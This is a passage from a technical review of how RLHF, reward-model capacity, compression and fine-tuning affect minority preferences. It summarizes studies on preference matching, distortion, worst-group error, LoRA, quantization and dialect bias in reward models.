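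Unlike the weight penalties in the previous section, preference matching changes the chatbot and not the reward model. It therefore cannot correct a wrong ranking, but it limits the damage. In the ridge example with a 10% share of health prompts, a preference-matching chatbot would give the direct response 63% of the time, which is the reward model's incorrect prediction of how often people would choose it. Ordinary policy training with β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities for the two responses, would raise that to 99.5%.

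Pure preference matching fails on real text, however. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF, and its text didn't read naturally. Almost every possible string of tokens is nonsense, and the reward model wasn't trained to score nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply preference matching only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

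The experiment measured how far the chatbot's relative probabilities for two responses differed from the reward model's, with zero meaning a perfect match. The conditional method reduced this mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64, and its average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens. A considerable mismatch remained, and the experiment did not compare the chatbot with groups of people.

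The KL penalty both rewards variety and favours text that is probable under the starting model. Slocum and colleagues keep some of the starting model's influence but give each effect its own strength, α for variety and β for the starting model. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref^{β/α}e^{r/α}. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, A's share in the 80/20 case is 72% if the starting model gives it 1% and 86% if the starting model gives it 99%. When the task was to write two-sentence stories about a doctor, ordinary training (DPO) kept producing a "Dr. Amelia". Their method produced more varied stories, with less garbled text than raising the temperature did.

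But the best results came from values of α between β and 1, and quality declined as α approached 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason. People disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the study's dataset, HH-RLHF, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority corrects mistakes, as a majority vote would.

Near-copies also complicate proportional matching. If the chatbot can phrase A in ten ways and B in one, and each version of A scores 1.39 higher than B, preference matching gives A 40 times as often. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) avoids this by setting a target for how often each perspective should appear, whatever its wording, and adding a penalty that grows as the chatbot's mix of perspectives departs from that target. Suppose the target is an even split, the penalty's strength is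 1 and the best responses from each side differ in reward by 1.39. As the KL penalty weakens, the higher-scoring perspective's share then approaches 80% instead of 100%. The developer has to choose the target, and the experiments with this method are preliminary.

### Positive reviews and short ones

The film-review experiment in MaxMin-RLHF seems to show policy training eliminating a minority preference. Chakraborty and colleagues built the preference data from the IMDb review dataset. The 80% majority preferred the more positive of two texts, as judged by a sentiment classifier, while the 20% minority preferred the shorter text regardless of sentiment. The researchers built both the reward model and the chatbot from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the reviews. After ordinary RLHF, the chatbot's reviews were still too long for the minority, although the majority had no preference about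 length.

The policy formula doesn't predict this loss. Take two equally positive reviews of different lengths. The minority chooses the shorter one and the majority splits evenly, so 60% of people choose the shorter one and the ideal reward gap is 0.41. If β = 0.1 and the chatbot is equally likely to write either review before training, it should write the shorter one 58 times as often as the longer one afterward. Policy training should therefore strengthen the preference for brevity along with the preference for positivity.

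The remaining explanations are the two raised earlier (a poorly fitted reward model, or longer reviews being more positive) and the possibility that training ended after GPT-2 had made the larger gains from sentiment. The researchers didn't vary the reward model's size, so the experiment can't show which is correct. When they used separate rewards for each group and trained for whichever group was currently worse off, GPT-2 wrote reviews that were both positive and short, so GPT-2 itself had enough capacity.

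The larger experiment, in which one group wanted elementary-level answers and the other wanted PhD-level answers, also included policy training. GPT-4 compared the trained chatbots' answers with the starting model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preference. Judged by the minority's preference, the trained chatbots won 44%, 48% and 45% of comparisons at group ratios of 2:1, 6:1 and 10:1. Training may have left the minority slightly worse off, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance.

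### How much average welfare is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how badly RLHF can serve a mixed population on average. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a Bradley-Terry rule. A parameter κ (β in the paper, but unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how reliably choices follow values. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over populations.

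Some loss is unavoidable if each person judges only one pair. Suppose κ = 5, and 20% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so it looks no better than the others in the data, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. As in the Pell Grant example, the comparisons barely reflect how much the minority cares. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method can have a distortion of about κ/2 when κ is large. Nash learning, which optimizes for a chatbot whose responses no allowed alternative would beat on average in pairwise votes, achieves this bound.

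RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, its distortion lies between roughly κ and κ²/4 for large κ. With a limit, it can grow exponentially, as in this example with three responses and κ = 5:

1. A majority of 97% values A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1. The other 3% value only B, at 1.
2. C makes up 99% of the responses sampled for comparison. B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.6% against 3.2%), because the 3% almost always choose B. The reward model therefore scores B above A.
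3. The starting model almost never produces C and splits evenly between A and B. The KL limit prevents a large increase in C but allows a complete shift from A to B.
4. The chatbot gives B nearly every time, for an average value of 0.03. A would have given 0.19.

With κ = 10, a similar construction gives a ratio of about 500. Here the chatbot serves a tiny minority at everyone else's expense, so high distortion does not necessarily mean that minorities are neglected.

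The example also depends on comparisons that mostly involve a response the starting model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons and the starting model match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of RLHF that clips the rewards. (Haghtalab worked on both papers.) In a representative case, the distortion grows like κ*B*, up to logarithmic factors, where *B* bounds the logarithm of the ratio of a response's frequency in the data to its frequency in the starting model. With no mismatch, the distortion is of order κ, the best possible up to a constant. The paper makes a strong case that the mismatch, rather than disagreement itself, causes the exponential result. Mismatches occur in practice, for instance when developers reuse comparisons of another model's responses.

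Neither result protects a minority, because the average can be high even when the minority gets nothing. Suppose 80% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 20% value them the other way round. Always giving A yields an average of 0.8, the highest possible without knowing who is asking, so the distortion is 1 even though the minority gets nothing. Preference matching gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The minority then sometimes gets the response it values, but the average falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 because more people get the wrong response.

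In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid this trade-off by letting the choice of response depend on the user's groups. They extend the optimal κ/2 guarantee to every group at once. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, their method reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.28 under Nash learning to 1.08.

### What a larger reward model would change

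A larger reward model would not make the chatbot's answers more varied in the 80/20 case. It might estimate the 80% more precisely, but with β = 0.1 the chatbot would still give A almost every time. An appendix to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to separate the causes of this lack of variety, using the probability that two independent responses are the same. That probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for the choices of two randomly drawn people, but almost 1 for the optimal policy with β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often. The training objective causes this difference of about 0.32, so more data or capacity can't remove it and can only bring the trained chatbot closer to the optimal policy.

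Dierking and colleagues trained language models to favour one side of a cultural-value question, such as individualism over collectivism. After the same number of training steps, models trained with a weaker KL penalty were worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. This happened with RLHF on Llama-3.1 and with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini. DPO uses no separate reward model, so reward model size cannot explain the DPO result. The preference data were deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a real 80/20 split.

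A developer who suspects the reward model should therefore check its subgroup accuracy before policy training begins, then vary β while keeping the same reward model. If the reward model already ranks a group's responses correctly on prompts it can recognize, policy training will strengthen that group's preference too. If the ranking is wrong, a small improvement in the reward model can greatly change the chatbot's answers. In the ridge example, raising health prompts from 20% to 30% of the data moved the direct response's lead from 0.09 to −0.16. With β = 0.01 and both responses equally likely at the start, the direct response's share of the chatbot's answers on health prompts would fall from 99.99% to almost zero.

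## What classifier research shows about model size, compression and minority groups

Much of the evidence that limited capacity harms minorities comes from classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. Differences in training method, starting point and available shortcuts explain most of the apparent disagreement among the early experiments, published between 2020 and 2022, about whether larger models help.

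### Small models and rare outcomes

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, trained two models to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Both used gradient boosting, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, but one model had 5 trees and the other had 50. In the data, 30% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, but the 5-tree model predicted a high income for only 6% of women. It therefore correctly identified at most about 55% of the high-earning women. The 50-tree model also predicted too few high incomes for women, but it came closer to the actual rate. The two models had similar overall accuracy, at 85% for the small model and 86% for the large one.

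A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10% of women have qualifications that give them a 65% chance of a high income, and the other 90% have a 5% chance, so the average chance is 11%. A model that can tell the two groups apart predicts a high income for the first group only and is right for 92% of all women. A cruder model gives every woman an 11% chance, predicts a high income for none of them, and is still right for 89%. If a third of the people in the data are women, the cruder model's overall accuracy is one percentage point lower.

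Even a model that is large enough can underestimate how often a group has a good outcome, because a yes-or-no prediction always picks the likelier outcome. If no woman in the data had more than a 50% chance of a high income, the most accurate model possible would predict a high income for none of them. In *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021) added random noise to the test scores of 5,000 simulated college applicants, and their classifiers underestimated admissions for the disadvantaged group more as the noise increased. Some of that increase would occur at any model size. The comparison between 5 and 50 trees is better evidence about capacity because both models learned from the same data.

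Regularization had a similar effect to a shortage of trees. Blanzeisky and Cunningham tested four kinds of classifier whose complexity they could control directly, and stronger regularization increased underestimation in all of them. Cunningham and Delany varied the weight penalty of a neural network on two small datasets in which they had marked some examples as an artificial minority. With a strong penalty, the network predicted the rare outcome too seldom. The shortfall was about the same for the minority and everyone else when the minority made up 30% of the examples with each outcome, but it was worse for the minority when they made up only 15% of the examples with the rare outcome.

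Underestimation can benefit the group concerned. Cunningham and Delany also predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A decision tree with 30 end points was more accurate on new cases than one with 1,349, but it considerably underestimated reoffending by white defendants, the smaller group in this comparison. A developer choosing the more accurate tree would have described this group less faithfully, but in its favour.

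### Larger models that do worse on the smallest groups

These results fit the capacity hypothesis, as does the theorem on limited model classes. But *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite pattern in image datasets with a spurious feature, a cue that usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and very few of the blond people are men.

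The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and measured the worst-group error, which is the error rate of the group the model classified least accurately. They also reweighted the training loss so that all four groups counted equally. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and more than 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image, although the wider networks had a lower average error. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a fairly small model with 90 features. The lowest among models large enough to fit all the training data was 42.4%.

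Sagawa and colleagues explain the reversal by memorization:

1. A small network that relies on the background misclassifies waterbirds on land. Reweighting makes those mistakes costly, so the network lowers its loss by learning what the birds look like.
2. A large network can rely on the background for most images and memorize the few exceptions. Its training loss then approaches zero, and multiplying a loss of zero by a large weight has no effect.
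3. Memorized images don't help with new ones. When a new waterbird appears on land, the large network goes by the background and gets it wrong.

They checked this explanation with artificial data, in which 90% of examples belonged to the majority groups and the cue was much less noisy than the real signal. A small model achieved a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the cue with noise, or kept it but made the groups equal in size, a large model had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models therefore increased worst-group error only when the groups were unequal in size and the cue was informative enough.

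Removing most of the majority examples also worked better than reweighting the data. A large model trained on what remained, less than 5% of the data, performed about as well as a small model trained on all of it, both on average and for the worst group. With so few majority examples left, relying on the shortcut no longer does much to reduce how much the model has to memorize.

### Training objective, pretraining and shortcuts

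The harm from size disappears under ordinary training, which gives every example the same weight. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the depth and width of several families of image and language models. Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any setting tested. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained 18-layer image network with a 152-layer one reduced worst-group error by about 18%. Larger pretrained versions of BERT, a language model, also did better on the worst group in MultiNLI, a dataset about the logical relation between two sentences. Size made little difference on CelebA, and networks trained from scratch got neither better nor worse as they grew.

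The two sets of results are compatible. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training, without reweighting, and found high worst-group error at every model size. Reweighting lowers that error in small models, but large models lose this benefit because they memorize the exceptions. Ordinary training doesn't give small models the benefit in the first place, so increasing model size can't remove it.

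Pretraining explains why size sometimes helped. In the Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, every model used features from the same frozen network, and the larger models only had more random combinations of them. Combining features cannot recover details of a bird that the frozen network left out. When Pham and colleagues repeated this set-up, worst-group error stayed at around 50% once there were more than 1,000 combinations. A larger pretrained network can supply better features. For a reward model, this suggests that a larger base model is more likely to help a minority than a more elaborate head on the same frozen features.

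A third experiment shows how much the training objective matters. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers with MinDiff, a penalty that grows when a model's outputs for two groups differ on examples with the same correct label. The penalty narrowed the gap between groups in small models but did almost nothing in large ones. A model that fits every training example makes no training errors on either group, so the penalty has nothing to correct, even if the model makes very unequal errors on new examples.

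Regularization restored the effect, and with suitable regularization the large models were fairer than the small ones. Early stopping gave the fairest large models on Waterbirds. Flooding, which reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a set level, worked best on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that stronger regularization lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models, though it somewhat increased their average error.

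Regularization can therefore help or hurt a minority. In the census data and the earlier ridge example, a simpler model loses a distinction that matters for the minority. In the large reweighted networks, regularization prevents the memorization that lets a network keep using a misleading shortcut. A developer can check which problem a model has by comparing a group's accuracy on training data and on new data. Low accuracy on both suggests that the model misses a distinction, while high accuracy only on the training data suggests memorization.

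Reward models are probably more like the classifiers that Pham and colleagues studied than like the reweighted ones. The standard Bradley-Terry loss weights all comparisons equally, the base model is pretrained, and training often makes only one pass over the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorize exceptions. A larger reward model should therefore either help a recognizable minority or make little difference to it. This would not follow if the developer gave minority comparisons extra weight and trained for many passes.

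### Few examples or wrong labels

The capacity hypothesis assumes that being rare in the data is itself a serious disadvantage. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* by removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data of standard classifiers, but not from the test data. In separate runs, they kept the whole group and changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, such as "high income" to "low income".

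The table shows the difference between the groups, in percentage points, in how often the model recognized a truly favourable case. It covers five of the eight combinations of dataset and group. The last uses NIH, a collection of chest X-rays in which the "favourable" case is a disease the model should detect.

| Dataset and group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped |
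|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Census income, unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending, African Americans | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment, ethnic minorities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |

Removing 80% of a group barely changed the gap, and removing the whole group clearly widened it in only two cases. Flipping a fifth of the favourable labels for women in the census data did as much damage as removing women altogether. The results for other models and fairness measures were broadly similar.

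This is consistent with the earlier calculations for health prompts, where rarity did harm only when combined with something else, such as a shortage of features or a strong penalty. Ceccon and colleagues used simple classifiers on the census data, but the features that predict a high income for men, such as education, presumably predict it for women too. A model can therefore learn much of what it needs about women from examples of men.

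Majority-vote labels closely resemble the flipped labels, since they turn a minority annotator's judgment into its opposite. Ceccon and colleagues report that when a fifth of the labels are flipped, leaving the group out of training can be preferable to including it. The evidence for that advice is weak. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

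The damage from flipped labels also depended on proxies, which are features that reveal group membership. In the census and X-ray data, a model could identify the disadvantaged group almost perfectly from other features, and flipped labels harmed mainly that group. In the employment data, group membership was much harder to infer. The model then recognized fewer favourable cases in both groups, so the gap between them grew less. Similarly, a reward model that cannot identify a group has to spread the influence of that group's choices over everyone. Proxies let a model learn a group's real preferences as readily as it learns mistaken labels.

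### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) offers a more direct test, because its rank limits how much training can change a language model. Two 2024 studies reached opposite conclusions about how this limit affects smaller groups.

In *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) found that low ranks did harm. They trained GPT-2 and OPT 1.3B, two fairly small language models, to classify the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and short sentences (SST2), after making one group artificially rare. The datasets have sentiment labels but no demographic ones, so the "minority" was apparently one of the two sentiments. The table shows the accuracy gap between the groups, in percentage points, for the mix labelled 25/75 in the paper.

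| Fine-tuning | GPT-2, IMDb | GPT-2, SST2 | OPT 1.3B, IMDb | OPT 1.3B, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Rank 8 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Rank 64 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| All weights | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 3.4 |

The pattern is clear for GPT-2 and almost absent for OPT. It is also less regular in the other mix, labelled 50/50, where GPT-2 had a smaller gap on IMDb at rank 64 than with full fine-tuning. The OPT figures for IMDb are identical in both mixes, which may be a copying error. Even at rank 2, accuracy on the minority was within 5 points of that of full fine-tuning, so low rank reduced performance on the minority but was far from erasing it.

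Das and colleagues also trained Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B to stop completing sentences about gender and sexuality with insults and stereotypes. Full fine-tuning removed most of the harmful completions. Fine-tuning at low ranks left most of them in place and kept the models' predictions closer to those of the original model. The experiment measured how well a model unlearns existing behaviour rather than how accurately it serves a group, but the result would matter for a reward model trained from a model that already favoured the majority's preferences.

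In *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and found no consistent harm to subgroups. They tested models with 86 million to 7 billion parameters on hate-speech detection, face classification, translation and text generation. For the classification tasks, they compared accuracy across religions, races and other groups, and measured how evenly errors and positive predictions were distributed. LoRA was sometimes worse for a subgroup and sometimes better. Raising the rank from very low values to 768 for an image model did not noticeably change its accuracy or fairness in classifying faces by gender. In translation, fairness was steady once the rank was high enough to produce good translations.

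Whether LoRA looked less fair than full fine-tuning could depend on the metric. When ViT-Base, a small image model, classified faces by gender, LoRA distributed errors less evenly across races than full fine-tuning did. But the two methods could look equally fair when compared on how often the model predicted "female" for each race. Neither measure corresponds exactly to subgroup accuracy in a reward model, where only the ranking of two responses counts.

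The tasks also differed. Das and colleagues deliberately made one group rare, or asked the model to abandon an established behaviour. Ding and colleagues mostly used groups as they occurred in the data, and chose settings in which LoRA could match full fine-tuning overall, which largely ruled out underfitting. They also ran their classification experiments five times with different random seeds, whereas Das and colleagues ran each experiment once by default. In a single run, a difference of a point or two between LoRA ranks could easily be due to chance.

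In both studies, the results depended on the base model. Das and colleagues found that rank mattered for GPT-2 but hardly for the larger OPT. Ding and colleagues found that LoRA lowered ViT-Base's accuracy at estimating the ages of Black people, but this disadvantage disappeared with Swin-v2-Large, a stronger image model. A strong base model may already represent the distinctions that matter for a minority group, in which case fine-tuning only has to use them and a low rank is enough.

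*FairLoRA*, by Sukumaran, Feizi and colleagues (2024), had similar results. It found that LoRA did not systematically disadvantage particular groups across three pretrained image models. Performance often dropped sharply below rank 4 and was stable from rank 8, and the rank needed for a fair result depended on the model and the dataset. These experiments all used models that are weak by 2026 standards, so low rank is probably less of a problem for a reward model built on a current model.

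### What compression removes

Developers also reduce capacity after training through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers. If rare information is the most fragile, these forms of compression should destroy it first.

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested their knowledge of common and obscure facts. The compressed models were still most accurate on well-known facts. But on PopQA, a set of factual questions graded by popularity, they usually lost a smaller share of the obscure facts they had known than of the better-known ones. After about 5% of its layers were removed, Llama 3.1 lost 19% of the obscure facts it had previously got right and 38% to 40% of the others. Mild quantization affected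 common and obscure facts at similar rates.

The pattern was less consistent on a second dataset, so the safest conclusion is that compression does not systematically destroy knowledge of rare facts faster than knowledge of common ones. It is not clear why obscure facts held up so well on PopQA. The model answered few of those questions correctly before compression, and some of its correct answers may have been easy guesses that a compressed model can still make.

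Wu and colleagues also found that averages hid changes for particular groups. After one form of 3-bit quantization, Llama's preference for gender-stereotyped answers hardly changed overall, but it rose by about 6 percentage points in examples about men and fell by about 4 in examples about women.

Rarity was not the main risk factor in an earlier pruning study either. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) pruned two kinds of language model by eight methods and looked for texts on which the pruned and unpruned versions disagreed. With the gentlest method, deleting half of BERT's weights changed its prediction for 5% of examples in a test of logical inference. In the datasets with many categories, the texts that caused disagreement occurred in rare and common categories alike. They tended to be longer and to contain more difficult words.

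Tropeano and colleagues emphasize that accuracy fell much more on these texts than on average, but this is partly because they selected texts whose predictions had changed. The finding about length and complexity is more informative, because it suggests that compressing a reward model would endanger preferences that depend on subtle features of a long response, whoever holds them.

Compressing a trained model differs from training a small one. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, a 2025 paper on how language models memorize facts, analyses an ideal learner that allocates a fixed capacity to whichever data lowers its average loss most. A fact-rich source gets no capacity until its share of the training data or the learner's total capacity passes a threshold. The same competition for capacity led the simple reward model to learn the programming feature instead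 of the health feature. Compression methods don't repeat that competition, so the resilience of obscure facts to pruning doesn't show that a small model would have learned them.

The comparison with facts also overstates the capacity a preference needs. A model has to store thousands of unrelated facts separately, whereas "be cautious on health questions" is a single rule that applies to every health question, and a pretrained model can already recognize them.

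### Speech recognition and the choice of measure

Speech recognition research compares groups of people more directly. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested compressed versions of Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models, on speakers of different ethnicities and accents. It measured word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per word spoken.

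Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, usually narrowed the relative gap in error rates between groups. The ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's fell in 21 of 27 settings, rose in 4 and stayed about the same in 2. All 4 increases involved one medium-sized pair of models. But the small models made more errors overall in all 27 settings, by as much as 31%, and Ginjala and colleagues describe distillation as making results worse for every group. The ratio fell because errors increased proportionally less for the worst-served group than for the best-served one.

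The ratio between two groups' error rates can narrow even as both groups get worse transcripts, as happened in one of their quantization experiments. Quantizing one of the smaller models to 4 bits raised the error rate from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian speakers and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African speakers. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, but the gap grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 percentage points.

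Pruning had more alarming results. Deleting half the weights of Whisper's large model raised the error rate by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers but by only 0.4 points for Asian speakers, the best-served group, which more than doubled the absolute gap between them. The effect grew with model size. In the smallest of the five models, pruning lowered the ratio between the worst and best error rates by 56% because it damaged the best-served group proportionally more. In the largest, it raised the ratio by 58%.

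Quantization showed the reverse trend. On one set of recordings, quantizing the smallest model to 4 bits significantly worsened transcripts for all seven accents, from 5.5 points for Canadian speakers to 13.2 for African speakers. In the largest model, the same method significantly affected only one accent. The number of parameters or bits left therefore does not predict which groups will suffer.

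Of the three methods, distillation is the closest to building a smaller reward model, since it trains a small network rather than damaging a large one. But the result gives no assurance about minority preferences, because a student that imitates a reward model learns its teacher's scores, including any ranking that goes against a minority.

### Where the analogy breaks down

All this evidence comes from tasks in which each input has one correct answer, whoever is asking. A waterbird on land is still a waterbird, and a spoken sentence has a correct transcript whatever the speaker's accent. One rule could in principle serve every group, so researchers can test whether a given model has the capacity to learn it. No such rule exists in the car example, because people want opposite answers to the same question.

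The difference sets a lower limit on worst-group error. If two groups always disagree about the same pairs, their accuracies add up to 100%, so the worse-served group has an error rate of at least 50% at any model size. A Waterbirds classifier has no comparable limit, which is why changing its size or training could move worst-group error between about 27% and 50%.

Reweighting also works differently when preferences conflict. On Waterbirds, it pushed small networks to rely on the bird itself, a feature that gives the right answer for every group. But when 80% of people prefer one of two responses and 20% prefer the other, weighting the groups equally produces a tie, with 50% accuracy for each. Any further weight on the minority reverses the ranking and reduces the majority's accuracy to 0%. Reweighting then determines which group's preference prevails, but doesn't help the model satisfy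 both.

Classifier researchers also know which cues are misleading. The background of a photograph does not determine a bird's species, so a classifier should not rely on it. In preference data, some annotators might use length as a shortcut when they judge hastily, while others may want longer responses. A developer cannot tell which from the comparisons, so suppressing the influence of length may remove an error for some people and a real preference for others.

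The finding that underrepresentation does little harm is particularly hard to apply to reward models. It depends on groups being similar enough that a model can learn about one from examples of the other. If a group's preferences are the opposite of everyone else's, a model trained on other people's data learns the wrong ranking for that group. In the health example, a reward model trained on no health comparisons would probably extend the general preference for directness to health questions and be right only 20% of the time.

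The analogy holds best for minority preferences that come with recognizable prompts. A health question is like a waterbird on land because the usual cue (here, directness) points to the wrong response, but the input contains enough information to identify the right one. Training reward models of several sizes on the same comparisons would show whether capacity is the obstacle. If it is, larger models should be more accurate on health questions, but where the two sides disagree about identical pairs, a model's accuracies for the two sides should still add up to 100%.

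## How accurately existing reward models serve different groups

Researchers have tested many released reward models for bias, but few of the tests measure subgroup accuracy. Most measure one of these things:

- whether a reward model's scores agree with choices that members of a group made themselves
- whether the reward model stays accurate on text in a group's dialect
- whether it gives different scores to content about a group, or to responses for people who say they belong to it

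The only way to tell whether a reward model has learned what a group prefers is to check how often its scores agree with the group's own choices. Suppose older people like short answers, but a reward model scores long ones higher. The model may handle their prompts well and give the same scores whether or not a user mentions being 70, but in most comparisons it still gives the higher score to the answer they like less.

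### Whose opinions the scores match

Among tests of released models, *Reward Model Perspectives* comes closest to measuring agreement with people's own choices. It compares seven reward models with people's answers in two datasets. OpinionQA has 493 questions from Pew surveys of the US public and sorts respondents into 60 groups by traits such as age, income and political party. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains feedback from people around the world on their own conversations with chatbots. It records each participant's age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, region and fluency in English. Little is known about who made the choices in many popular preference datasets, and Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) call PRISM a notable exception in *Rejected Dialects*.

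The comparison works as follows:

1. Give the reward model a question *q* with each possible answer *c*, and record the scores *r*(*q*, *c*).
2. Convert the scores into predicted shares:
$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}.$$
With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. Compare the predicted shares with the actual shares in a group. The alignment is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

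On PRISM, the reward models' alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.732 for the worst model to 0.930 for the best. How well a model aligned with a group depended much more on the model than on the group.

These figures measure alignment, not accuracy, and the less accurate of two models can have the higher alignment. Suppose 60% of a group prefers answer A to answer B. One reward model scores B 0.1 points higher than A, which predicts that 47.5% prefer A. Another scores A 3 points higher than B, which predicts 95.3%. For a survey question with two answers, the alignment is 1 minus the difference between the predicted and actual shares, so the first model gets 0.875 and the second gets 0.647. Yet the first model ranks B above A, while most of the group prefers A. A high alignment may mean only that a model's scores are close together.

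The seven models also tended to match the same groups best. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' orderings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

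The measure itself could produce part of this pattern. A model that gives every answer a similar score predicts that nearly equal shares of a group will choose each one, which is closer to how a divided group answers than a united one. Groups whose members share strong views would then rank low for every such model, whatever the model had learned about them.

PRISM could support a more direct test, since it records both the choices and who made them. However, the participants held their own conversations instead of judging a common set of responses. A reward model could therefore be less accurate for one group because that group asked harder questions, not because it had different tastes.

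### Telling the reward model who is asking

If hidden context is the problem, adding that context to the prompt might solve it. *Reward Model Perspectives* tried this on OpinionQA with three kinds of prompt. The first had a short self-description before the question, such as "I was born as a female." The second told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and the third included a survey question about the trait and its answer.

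None of them worked reliably. The effect sizes were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064), although all three were statistically significant because of the number of comparisons. Most models matched the target group's opinions better without the extra text.

This doesn't show that a reward model can't use such information. The study added it only at test time, and ordinary preference training does little to teach a model how a statement like "I was born as a female" should change the ranking. A fairer test would include the annotator's group in every training prompt and check whether subgroup accuracy improved.

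### Text in a group's dialect

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that Black people speak in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 comparisons without computer code from RewardBench and rewrote the prompts and responses in AAL, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule to be at least 91.4% accurate. For the spelling rules, AAL-speaking linguistics students had given the rewritten texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

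All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one example, the prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model correctly gave the higher score to a refusal in the original version, but in the AAL version it gave the higher score to a response that revealed the PIN.

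The labels came from the original comparisons, so AAL speakers did not make these choices. The experiment assumes that they would choose the same responses as everyone else, which is reasonable for the PIN example. It therefore measures how well a reward model recognizes a shared preference in unfamiliar wording, and cannot detect a preference that AAL speakers hold and others don't. Some of the drop may also come from the unnatural wording. A similar rewrite into another unfamiliar style would help show how much.

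The lowest accuracy on AAL text was about 64%, so none of the models came close to erasure on these comparisons. The drop still matters to people who write in AAL, because they would get worse rankings even when they want the same things as everyone else.

Mire and colleagues also found that all 17 models scored the original, standard-English responses higher on average than the AAL versions, even when the prompt was in AAL. The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, most of them from Twitter. Six models scored the standard-English version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

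A reward model that scores standard English above AAL may match AAL speakers' preferences. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than one that used standard English, on qualities that included trustworthiness. Only AAL speakers' own choices can show whether most of them feel the same way.

### Scores for content about a group or for its members

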